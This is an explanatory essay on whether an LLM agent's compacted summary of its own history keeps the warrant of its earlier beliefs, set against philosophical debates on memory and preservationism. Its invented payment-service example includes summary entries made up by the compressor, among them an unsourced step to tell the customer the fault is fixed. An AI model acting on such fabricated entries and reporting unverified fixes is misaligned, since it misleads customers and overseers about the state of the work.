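# Does an AI agent's summary of its own history keep the warrant of its earlier beliefs?

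## What happens when an agent compacts its history, and what is warrant?

Context compaction replaces an AI agent's working history with a much shorter summary, from which the agent continues its task. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) that repeatedly reasons about its task, calls a tool such as a search engine or a test runner, and reads the result. Compaction keeps long tasks going, since they produce far more text than the model can use well at once. A language model, usually the same one that runs the agent, writes the summary.

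After a compaction, the agent acts on about a page of statements, with most of the record of where they came from gone. People are in much the same position with what they remember. In a case adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*, someone knows that a colleague's name is Fred but has no idea who told them. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have long disagreed about such cases. Tyler Burge, Michael Dummett and David Owens hold that memory only preserves the justification a belief already had, while Jennifer Lackey and others after her hold that memory can also create justification. The same question arises for an agent's summary of its own work.

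### One compaction, step by step

A model can only take into account what fits in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) puts the windows of frontier models at 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or roughly 150 to 2,500 pages of dense text. Systems rarely wait for the window to fill before compacting, because a model's accuracy falls as its context grows, even when all the relevant information is still there. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites reported drops of 14 to 85 per cent from this effect, called context rot. It also notes that the AI company Anthropic recommends compaction at as little as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads.

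Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, give a convenient notation for what happens at that point. When the context exceeds its budget for the $t$-th time, it has four parts:

- $P$, the fixed prompt: the standing instructions and the user's task, which the system never compresses.
- $M_{t-1}$, the summary from the previous compaction (empty the first time round).
- $H_t$, the span of history since then: actions, reasoning and tool outputs.
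- $R_t$, the most recent interaction, which the system keeps word for word.

A compressor $C$, itself a language model with a prompt that tells it what to write down, takes in all four and produces a new summary:

$$M_t = C(P, M_{t-1}, H_t, R_t)$$

The new summary $M_t$ replaces both $M_{t-1}$ and $H_t$, and the agent continues from $P$, $M_t$ and $R_t$. At the next compaction, the compressor no longer has $H_t$ either, and works from $M_t$ and whatever has happened since. A result from the first stretch of a long job therefore reaches the fifth summary only if the compressor includes it in all five summaries or the agent comes across it again.

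In the systems that Min and Chen study, a summary is a list of short entries, each a single separable statement, under headings such as exact identifiers, constraints, decisions and open tasks. They analysed 667 summaries from one widely used compressor, OpenClaw, and counted 26,881 entries, or about forty per summary. They call an entry *supported* if its content is established by the previous summary or by an output of the environment (anything a tool returned, as opposed to anything the model wrote). Some entries fail this test, since compaction prompts commonly ask for decisions and next steps as well as results. But if the compressor makes up a claim at one compaction and nothing removes it, the claim counts as supported at the next, because the previous summary now contains it. An entry can therefore be supported even if no one ever had good reason to believe it.

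Cim and colleagues state that compaction reduces the number of tokens in the context by 90 to 99 per cent, but their measurements show that this holds only for long histories. They had four open models, from 8 to 120 billion parameters, summarise inputs of different lengths, and summary length grew much more slowly than input length. Inputs of 2,048 tokens produced summaries averaging 981 tokens (48 per cent of the original), inputs of 32,768 produced 1,391 (4 per cent), and inputs of 98,304 produced 3,015 (3 per cent). If those ratios carry over to a system that compacts at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, the reduction would be closer to 75 to 90 per cent. Larger commercial models may also behave differently.

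The same study found that chance partly determines what survives compaction. Cim and colleagues ran each compaction ten times with identical input and an identical prompt, then compared the summaries by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same content and values near 0 mean almost none in common. The average similarity was between 0.65 and 0.83, depending on the model, at 4,000 tokens of input, and between 0.47 and 0.62 at 96,000. Two runs of one agent with the same history can therefore produce noticeably different summaries.

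The compressor must also choose what to keep without knowing what the agent will need. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a first name fitting several clues. It had partly verified "Tom" and had not yet checked "Declan" or "Brian". The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification, and the agent never went back to Tom, which was the right answer. No error message appeared, because every later step was consistent with the summary. In the team's coding and web-browsing tests, omissions of this kind made up roughly 90 per cent of the failures that compaction caused.

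Several arrangements go under the name of context management, and they differ in what they leave the agent with.

- In self-summary, which Min and Chen call the standard design, one and the same model serves as agent and as compressor.
- Under clearing of tool outputs, the system deletes old results and leaves the rest of the transcript as it was.
- Eviction removes whole entries from the transcript by a fixed rule. In the scheme of Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, the agent marks off its work in episodes as it goes, and the rule strips reasoning first, then bulky outputs, then smaller tool interactions, then entire episodes, while the user's messages stay.
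- Other systems keep a copy of the full history on disk and fetch passages from it when they seem relevant.

Eviction deletes text without rewriting it, though Semenov and Dorofeev's scheme keeps a short description that the agent wrote when it closed an exploratory episode. A copy on disk preserves the evidence, but the agent has to look it up. Self-summary without such a copy is the hard case and the one most like ordinary forgetting.

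### Warrant, entitlement and defeat

Warrant is whatever makes a belief epistemically proper to hold, given the aim of getting things right. A man who looks out of the window, sees rain and believes that it is raining has warrant for his belief. If he believes it because he wants rain, he has no warrant, even if it is raining.

Some warrant consists of reasons that the believer can state. A traveller believes that the train leaves at 9.12, and if someone asks why, she can point to the timetable. Burge calls the rest *entitlement*, which is warrant that a believer has without needing to grasp or state the reasons for it. A four-year-old who sees a dog on the lawn is entitled to believe that a dog is there, even though she has no views on whether eyesight is reliable. Burge uses "justification" only for warrant by reasons, but most writing on memory, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy,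 uses it for both kinds, so the question of whether memory preserves justification is generally about warrant.

Knowledge requires more than this. According to the encyclopedia, a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, her belief is justified, and the justification is connected to the truth by more than luck. Suppose you see someone in a postal uniform and conclude that your mail is about to arrive. The person is only trying on a Halloween costume, but the real postal worker happens to be round the corner. Your belief is justified and true, but you don't know that your mail is about to arrive. A well-justified belief can also be false. So finding that a summary entry is correct does not show that the agent was justified in relying on it.

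Justification can also be lost. A *defeater* is something that cancels a belief's warrant. In the encyclopedia's example, you saw what looked like boxes in the basement this morning, so you believe there are boxes there. You have prima facie justification, which holds unless something defeats it. Then your spouse tells you that the children have carried all the boxes outside to build a fort. This is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the belief is false. If your spouse had said instead that the room you looked into was the attic, you would have learned nothing about the basement, but what you saw would no longer support your belief. This is usually called an undercutting defeater. Ultima facie justification is what remains once all defeaters are counted.

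Defeaters also differ in whether the believer accepts them. If you accept what your spouse says but still believe in the boxes, the defeater is *doxastic*, meaning that you believe something that counts against your belief. If you dismiss the remark for no good reason, the defeater is *normative*, meaning that you do not accept it but should. You lose your warrant in both cases.

The example of the colleague called Fred illustrates *forgotten evidence*, where a person keeps a belief but has lost the grounds on which he formed it. Most people judge that such a belief can remain justified. This judgement is awkward for evidentialism, the view that the justified attitude is the one that fits the evidence a person has, because he no longer has the original evidence. People forget their evidence bit by bit over years, but an agent loses nearly everything in $H_t$ in a single compaction.

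### What it means for an agent to believe something

For this question, an agent's belief is any content that it stores and uses as true in reasoning and action. For example, if its summary contains the entry "the server listens on port 8080" and the agent sends requests to that port without checking, it believes that the server listens there. An entry the agent never uses is not a belief, nor is a sentence it keeps only as someone else's opinion. This definition implies nothing about consciousness.

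Two camps, which *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) labels inflationism and deflationism, disagree about whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. On the favourable side, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, consider agents that keep a written memory, such as the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town whose characters run on a language model. They argue that the best candidate for such an agent's belief that *P* is a sentence in its memory with the content *P*. One agent with the stored goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited the other residents and took up their suggestions, as a creature with beliefs and desires would. They find that almost all the main philosophical theories of belief allow such stored sentences to count as beliefs. An exception is theories that make conscious experience part of belief, on which an agent without experiences would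 be a borderline believer at most.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether degrees of belief can predict a model's answers. They gave each model 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases, in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and Smolin and Wilder conclude that such models are usefully described as holding beliefs. A sceptic can accept the result but deny that predicting answers is enough to establish belief. Because the requests supplied the facts of each case, the experiment provides evidence about the coherence of a model's answers but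 very little about its memory.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meaning only because speakers have intentions and beliefs about what the words mean. An LLM, they argue, learns to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it might have are about statistical correlations between tokens rather than what words mean. Part of their case is that a model encodes "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, for the animal and the sports equipment. This is true of the initial vector, but later layers adjust it to the surrounding words, so this part of the argument is weaker than the rest.

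Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) raise a narrower doubt in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, while leaving open whether LLMs have beliefs. They ask whether a model endorses a proposition, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it, which is close to the modest definition. They then challenged models on plain facts, such as that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and found lines of conversation that led models to reverse or suspend these commitments. Some models accepted Barcelona as the capital after an appeal to friendship and trust. Newer models held out longer in some cases. A belief in the modest sense may evidently be short-lived, and the definition does not require it to last.

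In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which lets us discuss belief-like states without first deciding whether they are real beliefs. He also argues that the quasi-agent we talk to is bound to a conversation-based thread of memory. On that view, a compaction rewrites part of the thread that makes it this particular agent.

Suppose an agent treats an entry in its summary as true and acts on it. Before the compaction, the content of that entry had a certain warrant or none. On the modest definition, the question is whether the entry still has the same warrant, has lost it, or now rests on something new and perhaps weaker. A reader persuaded by Hattiangadi and Schoubye can instead ask what the people who run the agent would be warranted in believing if they had only the summary. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true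 beliefs and knowledge from a model's outputs.

### A constructed example

In an invented example, an agent is repairing a payment service, the software a company uses to collect money from its customers. After the agent has worked on the code and logs for a long time, the system compacts the agent's history into a summary with six entries.

| Entry in the summary | What lay behind it before the compaction |
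|---|---|
| (a) "All 412 tests pass" | The agent saw this in a tool output. |
| (b) "The retry function cannot loop for ever" | The agent reached this by a long argument about the code. The compaction discarded the argument. |
| (c) "The old customer table is unused" | The agent read this in a code comment. The history also held a warning that the comments are out of date, and the compressor dropped the warning. |
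| (d) "Failures cluster after midnight" | The pattern was visible in the logs, but the agent had never drawn this conclusion. It appears for the first time in the summary. |
| (e) "The supplier's interface changed on Tuesday" | The history had this only as "possibly, according to one forum post". |
| (f) "Next, tell the customer the fault is fixed" | This has no source. |

The agent continues from the left-hand column, together with the fixed prompt and the latest interaction. It has no copy of the history on disk.

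## What does preservationism claim about memory?

The agent repairing the payment service has to act on six statements whose grounds it no longer has. Preservationism, long the orthodox view in the epistemology of memory, explains why a person in that position can often go on believing. It combines two claims. The *keeping claim* is that a belief that was justified when formed stays justified in memory unless something defeats it. The *no-generation claim* is that memory never supplies justification of its own, so a belief held from memory is justified only if it was justified earlier through some other source, such as perception or reasoning.

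### Two claims under one name

Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, gives the keeping claim a precise form, which comes to this:

> If S forms a justified belief that *p* at time $t_1$ and keeps it in memory until a later time $t_2$, then at $t_2$ the belief is prima facie justified via memory.

This condition is sufficient, so any belief with the right past is justified now, even if the person is not thinking about it, cannot recall why she formed it and has nothing else in mind that supports it. A defeater can still remove the justification.

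Jennifer Lackey stated the no-generation claim in order to attack it, and called it the Preservation View of Memory. Senor (2007), in *Preserving Preservationism*, repeats her formula in his reply to her. For justification, it amounts to this:

> S justifiably believes that *p* on the basis of memory at $t_2$ only if (i) S justifiably believed that *p* at an earlier time $t_1$, and (ii) S's justification at $t_1$ came from a source other than memory.

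The same two clauses apply to knowledge. A belief can be justified from memory only if it has the right past. Without clause (ii), a memory belief could get its justification from an earlier memory belief, and that one from a still earlier one, with no perception or reasoning anywhere in the series. Senor also explains that "on the basis of memory" must mean that the person recalls the belief and has no fresh support for it. If you guess a neighbour's age and later see her passport, the passport justifies your belief, so the case does not count against the claim.

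Either the keeping claim or the no-generation claim can be true while the other is false. If a belief loses its justification as soon as the person forgets the grounds for it, memory neither creates justification nor keeps it, so only the no-generation claim is true. Only the keeping claim is true if, as epistemic conservatives such as Gilbert Harman and Matthew McGrath hold, merely believing something gives a person some justification for continuing to believe it. A justified belief then stays justified, but a baseless belief also becomes justified once the person has held it for a moment.

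Frise complains that critics have often attacked the no-generation claim under the name "preservationism" and left the keeping claim untouched. Michael Huemer, for example, rejects the combination of the two claims, but his alternative implies the keeping claim. Frise's version of the no-generation claim requires that the *justification* came from elsewhere beforehand, whereas Lackey's clause (i) requires that the person already held the justified *belief*. The difference matters when someone takes in a detail without forming a belief about it, as the agent did with the midnight failures in its logs.

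Justification also comes in degrees, and Senor states his own view in those terms. Let $J(t)$ be how well justified a belief is at time $t$. If the person gains no new evidence or other support between $t_1$, when she formed the belief, and $t_2$, then

$$J(t_2) \le J(t_1)$$

The belief's justification may fall, for instance if her memory is unreliable, but it cannot rise just because she has held the belief for a long time. The keeping claim requires some justification to remain at $t_2$, but it does not specify how much. Huemer thinks that the passage of time lowers justification because it brings new chances of error. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, Frise doubts that time as such can matter, because one person might take a year to reach the same state of mind that another reaches in an hour. He also reports an argument by Laurence BonJour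 and Thomas Kelly that forgetting very strong evidence should reduce a belief's justification at least somewhat. A preservationist can accept this, provided that some justification always remains.

### What memory carries, according to Dummett and Owens

In *Testimony and Memory*, Michael Dummett (1994) approaches memory through testimony, the philosophers' term for learning something from another person's word. He begins with the courtroom, where a witness may testify only to what he knows "of his own knowledge". If a witness knows something solely because another witness told him, his agreement with her adds no weight to what she said. The court also cannot cross-examine him on the foundations of a second-hand report, and information tends to become corrupted as it passes from person to person. Historians must use such reports because often nothing else exists. Dummett thinks the legal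 approach has had too much influence on epistemologists, some of whom hold that a person can know only what he knows at first hand.

Dummett himself holds that testimony transmits knowledge from one person to another, however the speaker acquired it. He does not count testimony as a source of knowledge, still less a ground. If a friend tells you that the bridge is closed, your friend passes on something they had already found out. Memory similarly maintains knowledge that a person acquired earlier by other means. Dummett considers the analogy so close that a sceptic cannot accept memory as a channel for knowledge and reject testimony. He finds it equally short-sighted to refuse to believe something because you were only told it or because you only remember it.

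Owens (1999), in *The authority of memory*, discusses someone who remembers that Hitler committed suicide but not how he learned it. Owens argues that whatever first justified this belief is what justifies it now, even though the person can no longer produce that justification. Some philosophers propose instead that the memory itself is present evidence for the belief. Owens objects that to believe something is to have closed the question, whereas a person who treats his own memory as one more clue still has the question open.

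According to Owens, memory preserves a belief's rationality by holding the belief in place with a force he calls cognitive inertia, which is proportional to the strength of the original evidence. If the evidence was strong, it takes strong counter-evidence to reopen the question. But the force has to come from the evidence. Owens imagines a man prone to groundless jealousy who, in a calm moment, reasonably concludes that his partner is faithful. He knows that the conviction will not last, so he has a hypnotist fix it in place at exactly the strength that the evidence deserves. If the hypnosis would have worked just as well whatever the man had been inclined to believe, it preserves his belief but not the belief's rationality.

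Owens also separates whether a belief is justified from whether it is reasonable to leave it alone. Suppose the person originally accepted Hitler's suicide out of wishful thinking, while the evidence was still unclear, and has forgotten this. Years later he reads that a witness saw an elderly Hitler in South America, and he dismisses the report. His belief is unjustified, because it never had good grounds for memory to preserve. Even so, he may be reasonable not to reopen the matter, since as far as he can tell this memory is like any other.

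Owens argues in *Reason Without Freedom* (2000) that memory and testimony can both preserve a justified belief without preserving the evidence that would justify it. A believer who relies on memory in this way transfers responsibility for the belief to his earlier self. With testimony, the responsibility passes to another person.

Dummett and Owens therefore agree that memory creates nothing and that it resembles testimony, but they differ over what it preserves. Dummett holds that it preserves knowledge, so his thesis does not settle what happens to a belief that is well supported but false. Owens holds that it preserves rationality, which a false belief can have and which comes in degrees. His account also allows more ways for memory to go wrong, because a belief can survive but be held more firmly than its evidence ever warranted. Frise reads him as holding that a remembered belief stays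 at least as well justified as it was at the start. Owens himself is more cautious. He writes that someone with a good memory holds a belief less firmly over time, as the risk of error grows.

### The argument from forgotten evidence

Senor believes that Lincoln was assassinated in Ford's Theater. When he formed this belief, he could presumably have cited a reliable teacher or a history book, but he has long since forgotten which. Preservationists draw their main argument, which has five premises, from his case.

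1. The belief was justified when Senor formed it.
2. He has since lost his direct evidence for it and has gained no more.
3. The belief is still justified.
4. If it is still justified, then either something he has now justifies it or its earlier justification has lasted.
5. Nothing he has now is enough to justify it.
6. Therefore its earlier justification has lasted.

Few philosophers deny premise 3, because the same reasoning would imply that people lack most of their general knowledge, such as the boiling point of water or the dates of the First World War. Premise 2 has to concern *direct* evidence. Frise points out that a person always has some indirect evidence for his beliefs, since he has reason to think that he is a rational agent and that most of his beliefs are justified.

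The main disagreement is over premise 5. Teroni supports it with an example in *The Epistemological Disunity of Memory*. John and Mark both believe that Alfred Dreyfus, the French officer convicted of treason in 1894, was innocent. John read it in a serious book, while Mark came to believe it for fanciful reasons, and both have completely forgotten how they came to believe it. Their present states of mind are indistinguishable, but Teroni finds it obvious that John's belief is better justified than Mark's. If so, the difference in justification must come from the past. Philosophers who think that only present evidence matters will deny this difference and point to something both men still have, such as a feeling of remembering.

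The argument favours the keeping claim because its conclusion follows directly from that claim. On that claim, Senor's belief is justified now because it was justified before and he has kept it. Senor adds that his memory for important historical facts is generally reliable, so he does not treat the past justification as the whole explanation. The argument does not support the no-generation claim, because memory could preserve the justification of this belief and still create justification for others.

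The keeping claim is also attractive because it explains how beliefs can be justified while they are merely stored, as most of a person's beliefs are at any moment. Two otherwise opposed theories imply the claim. Epistemic conservatives think that having held a belief gives some justification for keeping it, so having held a justified belief must give at least as much. Process reliabilists think that a belief's justification depends on how reliably the process behind it yields truths. Many of them hold that memory is conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually yields true beliefs when it starts from true ones. They also hold that a justified belief stays justified if a conditionally reliable process sustains it.

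### Frise's three dilemmas

Frise tries to show that the keeping claim is either false or much less useful than it seems. He asks preservationists three questions and argues that both possible answers to each create problems for their view.

Suppose Smith has a stored belief that he justifiably formed some weeks ago, and he has forgotten his evidence for it. At noon today, a perfect mental copy of Smith pops into existence, with the same beliefs and experiences, but all of the copy's apparent memories are misleading. If the copy's belief is not justified, two people with identical minds differ in what they are justified in believing, even though the copy has no past in which he could have made a mistake. This is a version of the new evil demon problem, and Frise notes that even many reliabilists adjust their theories to avoid it. If the copy's belief is justified, the claim that memory preserves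 justification cannot explain why, because the copy has no earlier justification to preserve. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman propose that a disposition to recall something as known is enough to give a stored belief prima facie justification. Their proposal covers both Smith and his copy without appealing to the past.

The best reply is to accept that the copy's belief is justified. The keeping claim states one sufficient condition for justification, and it can be true even if the copy meets a different one. Frise accepts that this answer does not make the claim false, but he objects that Conee and Feldman's simpler theory would then explain the justification on its own. That objection has force only if the simpler theory succeeds, and McGrath and Senor have asked why a disposition to recall something should be evidence for it. Frise has also raised objections to the theory elsewhere.

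His second dilemma is about forgotten evidence that turns out to be bad. Brown learned something years ago from a textbook, *United States History*, and has forgotten both the evidence and the book. Today she discovers that *United States History* is mostly false. Her mental twin makes the same discovery, but learned the same thing from another book, *American History*, which she has also forgotten.

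If the discovery destroys Brown's justification, she loses it without any way of noticing, while her twin, who has the same beliefs and evidence, keeps hers. Such losses would be common, because people remember so little about the sources of their beliefs. If Brown's justification survives, she keeps it only because she forgot the book, since remembering it would have required her to give up the belief. Frise calls this result grandfathering: an old belief based on discredited evidence stays justified, although nobody could now justifiably form a new belief on that evidence.

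Owens's distinction between a justified belief and a reasonable believer is the best answer to this dilemma, although he did not devise it for this case. Brown's belief has lost its justification, because the only grounds it ever had were no good. But she has no reason to reconsider it, so she is not being irrational, which explains why it would seem unfair to criticise her. This answer implies that a careful person may have no way of telling that her belief has become unjustified, and philosophers who think that justification depends only on a person's state of mind will reject that. Of the three dilemmas, this one damages the keeping claim most.

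The last dilemma concerns failed recollection. Three people have the same justified belief, and someone asks each of them about it. One recalls the answer vividly and another dimly. The third, Black, can't recall it at all and doesn't even feel that it is on the tip of his tongue, although the belief is still in his memory. Is Black's belief now less justified than it was a moment ago?

If it is not, Black is as well justified as someone who recalled the answer vividly. But someone who recalled it dimly is less well justified than someone who recalled it vividly, because how confident we should be depends roughly on how easily we recall something. Black, who recalled nothing, would then be better justified than someone who recalled the answer dimly, which is absurd.

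If Black's belief *is* less justified, something must explain the loss. His failure is not evidence that the belief is false or that his original grounds were poor. The only promising explanation Frise finds is that justification from memory requires a disposition to recall, and Black now has reason to doubt that he has one. But in that case Conee and Feldman's theory already explains the loss.

A preservationist can answer that vivid recall *adds* justification. The person who recalls vividly is then better justified than Black, and the absurd conclusion no longer follows. Frise objects that a belief just short of knowledge could then become knowledge merely because its owner recalled it. He adds that most preservationists deny that recollection can raise a belief's justification above its preserved level. This second objection works only against people who also hold the no-generation claim.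 Someone who holds only the keeping claim can accept that recall adds justification, but she still has to explain why recollection should be able to turn a belief into knowledge.

### What this means for a summary entry

Suppose a summary contains the entry "All 412 tests pass", but the compaction deleted the tool output that supported it. The agent justifiably believed this before the compaction and still treats it as true. If the summary counts as the agent's memory, which is open to dispute, the keeping claim implies that the belief is still prima facie warranted. The agent could then rely on the result without rerunning the tests, even though it can no longer point to the output. If it later changes the code, it has a reason to doubt that the tests still pass, and this may defeat the warrant in the ordinary way.

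The keeping claim covers only what the agent justifiably believed beforehand. "The supplier's interface changed on Tuesday" falls outside it, because the history contained this only as a possibility. The no-generation claim then rules out any warrant that would come merely from the entry's presence in the summary. The same goes for an entry that the compressor made up. Later summaries may count it as supported in Min and Chen's sense, but for a preservationist it is as unwarranted in the tenth summary as it was in the first. If $w_k$ is the strength of an entry's warrant after the $k$-th compaction, and the agent gains no new support for it, Senor's version implies that

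$$w_0 \ge w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$$

Repeating a claim from one summary to the next therefore does not confirm it, just as a witness in Dummett's courtroom adds no evidence by repeating what another witness told him.

Like John and Mark, two agents could also have identical summaries but different warrant, if one saw the tests pass and the other guessed. Neither agent could tell from its summary which it had done, though an engineer with the full log could. Brown's difficulty arises here too. Suppose an agent later learns that one of its two test runners reports a pass whenever it crashes. If the summary does not record which runner produced the result, the agent cannot tell whether the discovery affects the entry. On the answer drawn from Owens, if the faulty runner produced the result, the entry has lost its warrant and the agent cannot find this out from the summary.

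Preservationists would disagree about what to require of the compressor. An epistemic conservative would ask only whether the agent believed the content before the compaction. A reliabilist would also ask how often the process turns true beliefs into true entries, which has to be measured. Owens's account is more demanding, because it requires the evidence itself to sustain the belief at the right strength. A compressor that would have written the same unqualified sentence however weak the support resembles the hypnotist. The agent keeps the belief, but the belief loses its original rationality, even if the tests did pass.

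## Why does Burge hold that memory carries warrant through long reasoning?

Burge's argument concerns chains of reasoning, whereas the argument from forgotten evidence concerns single beliefs, such as where Lincoln was shot. He holds that nobody could reach a warranted conclusion by a long argument unless memory carried the warrant of the earlier steps to the later ones. If he is right about people, an agent whose work is too long to fit in its context window seems to need memory that does the same.

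### Two ways of relying on memory

Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) begins with Descartes's remark that a reasoner can know that the last link of a long deduction connects with the first, even if she cannot take in all the links at once and only remembers going through them one by one. Descartes accepted that long deductions are more open to error than what we grasp in a single act, but he still counted some of their conclusions as known with certainty.

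Suppose a mathematician proves a lemma, or intermediate result, on Monday and needs it for a theorem on Wednesday. She could reason that she remembers proving it and has a good memory for such things, so it is probably true. Memory then supplies premises about her and her past, from which she infers the lemma. Or she could simply use the lemma in her proof, in which case memory supplies the lemma itself.

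Burge calls memory in this second role *purely preservative*. Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, quote his description of how memory preserves the links of a demonstration "together with their judgmental force" and makes them available later. The force of a step is how the reasoner holds it, for instance as something she accepts rather than merely supposes. Burge contrasts this role with *substantive* uses of memory, where the justification depends on premises about memory.

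According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, his later paper "Memory and Persons" (2003) distinguishes preservative memory from remembering an experience, such as blowing out the candles on your fourteenth birthday, and from recalling a fact that you did not witness. Preservative memory preserves a content along with its warrant and the attitude the person took to it.

Burge cares about the distinction because he wants to protect a priori warrant, whose force does not come from sense experience. The usual example is mathematics. But we learn from experience how reliable our memories are, so a proof that included premises about memory would be partly empirical.

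### The argument, premise by premise

Put together from the papers of 1993 and 2003, the argument runs as follows.

1. In a long proof, the reasoner relies on earlier steps whose grounds she no longer has in view.
2. To use such a step, she must either prove it again, support it with a premise about her memory, or use it with the warrant it already had.
3. If she had to prove every step again whenever she used it, she could never complete a long proof.
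4. If she had to add premises about her memory, the conclusion would rest partly on them and would lack the warrant proper to proofs.
5. Long proofs do give their conclusions the warrant proper to proofs.
6. Therefore she can use earlier steps with the warrant they already had, and memory passes that warrant on.

Premise 1 is safe as long as the proof is long. In *Is Memory Preservation?*, Matthen accepts that experience stays available briefly in a kind of buffer. When he says his name, he is still aware of the first sound as he utters the last, and he thinks grasping a proof might work the same way. This could hardly work for a thirty-page proof.

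Premise 2 is the weakest because it omits the possibility that memory gives a step *new* warrant without supplying a premise. Matthen describes a rule that permits us to use what we seem to remember, just as a rule of logic permits an inference without being one of the premises. Such a rule could transmit old warrant, as Burge thinks, or create new warrant. Burge has a good answer for proofs. If memory created the warrant, a lemma that a mathematician guessed on Monday would be as well warranted on Wednesday as one she had proved, provided she remembered both in the same way. A theorem that depended on the guess would then be as well established as any other. Few mathematicians would agree, but an epistemic conservative might accept part of this result and say only that the guessed lemma has *some* warrant.

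Premise 3 holds because the steps of a proof depend on one another. To prove the fortieth step again, the reasoner would have to go back through the thirty-nine before it, and by the time she finished, she would no longer have the first of them in mind.

Christensen and Kornblith attack the reasoning behind premise 4. They agree that premises about memory would make a justification empirical, but they doubt that relying on the premise that memory is reliable differs deeply from relying on memory itself. Burge replies that extra premises would not free anyone from relying on memory. The mathematician would still need memory to keep the premise "my memory is good" in mind while she applied it. If every use of memory required a premise about memory, no reasoning would be free of such premises, and Burge finds this unacceptable.

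He does not claim that memory is infallible. If a proof uses 200 remembered steps, and each has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being remembered correctly, the chance that all of them are correct is

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

The mathematician runs this risk whether or not she mentions her memory, but Burge's claim is about where the support for her conclusion comes from. *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) reports him as holding that the justificatory force of a preserved belief does not depend on how reliable the preserving process is. This seems to conflict with his general theory, which *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham 2018) describes as holding that warrant always requires a capacity that is reliable in normal conditions. The two claims are compatible if memory must be reliable to preserve a belief's warrant but adds no warrant of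 its own.

Someone could also reject premise 5 and say that long proofs give only empirical warrant. Christensen and Kornblith lean this way, although they concede that their argument does not rule out a priori reasoning over time in principle. This objection matters little for an agent repairing software, since most of its conclusions were empirical to begin with. The agent needs only the weaker premise that a long argument can give its conclusion the support that its steps provide.

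### Does the way a belief was learned still count?

Christensen and Kornblith describe Annie, who believes Pythagoras's theorem but has forgotten how she learned it. She may have seen a proof, or taken another student's word for it after considering whether he was lying. They ask whether her belief is justified a priori.

If her belief in the theorem is not justified a priori, even when she once worked through a proof, then relying on preservative memory does make a belief empirical after all. If it is justified a priori simply because preservative memory now holds it, then so is her belief that George Washington was President, which she holds in the same way. The only other option is that the justification depends on how she learned the theorem. But then two people could have the same beliefs, reasons, abilities and memories today, and one would be justified a priori in believing the theorem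 and the other empirically, because only one of them did a proof twenty years ago.

Burge accepts this last answer in *Interlocution, perception, and memory* (1997), his reply to Christensen and Kornblith. Graham reports Burge's position there as being that preservative memory generates no warrant and is neutral between a priori and empirical warrant, so a preserved warrant is of the same kind as the original. Christensen and Kornblith admit that a philosopher who lets justification depend on facts outside a person's present state of mind may find this acceptable. Anyone who thinks that John's belief about Dreyfus is better justified than Mark's already accepts the same kind of dependence on the past.

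### Does memory preserve anything unchanged?

Christensen and Kornblith also argue that Burge is wrong about how memory works. He seems to treat it as a hall of records that files a belief and later returns it. According to the psychology they cite, a person's other beliefs shape what she takes in, keeps and retrieves.

Christensen and Kornblith illustrate this with Sophie and Sam, who both believe that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. Both formed the belief for good reasons that they have since forgotten, and each still remembers it only because it connects with their other beliefs about the Vikings. Sophie got those other beliefs from an excellent course. Sam got his from a crackpot's book, which claims, for example, that the Vikings invented the electric light bulb. The book does not discuss whether the Vikings preceded Columbus, but Sam would have forgotten that they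 did without the beliefs he got from it. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's is not.

Burge could reply that a belief can be necessary for remembering something without being part of the justification for it. He makes a similar point about geometry, where someone may need a diagram to see that a theorem is true although the diagram is not part of the proof. On this reply, Sam's foolish beliefs preserve the good one but do not support it, and his original reasons still count. Christensen and Kornblith reject the reply, mainly because they find it obvious that Sam's belief is unjustified. This is not so obvious, because Sam had good reasons, nothing has defeated them, and what he believes has not changed. However, the reply commits Burge to saying that a belief can keep its full warrant while surviving for a bad reason. Owens would disagree, because he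 requires that the strength of the evidence be what sustains the belief.

Matthen's objection goes further. He agrees with Burge that we may use what we remember without a premise about memory, but he denies that memory preserves beliefs. He thinks it preserves a *trace*, which the mind combines with other information to construct a belief. He once believed that Rob Feenie was the executive chef at Lumière, a restaurant in Vancouver. Then a friend told him that the restaurant now listed someone else. Matthen forgot nothing, yet he went from believing that Feenie *is* the chef to believing that he *was*. The same trace can therefore yield different beliefs, depending on what else he believes. He also once believed that a pound was worth 2.2 Canadian dollars, but the reasons he had then are not adequate reasons for believing it now. To use a remembered sentence in the present tense, he needs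 the further premise that things have not changed.

Burge can accept this limit on preservation. Memory can preserve the belief that Feenie was the chef at a certain time, with its original warrant, but the belief that he is still the chef needs additional support. The problem does not arise for proofs, because a lemma does not go out of date. Matthen says that even "7 + 5 = 12" needs updating, in that we must take into account that arithmetical sentences always express the same proposition. But it is hard to see how updating that can never change anything could remove warrant.

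The objection matters more for summaries because many entries are in the present tense. "All 412 tests pass" was true of the code at one moment. "The retry function cannot loop forever" is timeless if it refers to a fixed version of the function. If it refers to whatever the file now contains, it holds only until someone edits that function or something it relies on.

### From proofs to everything we remember

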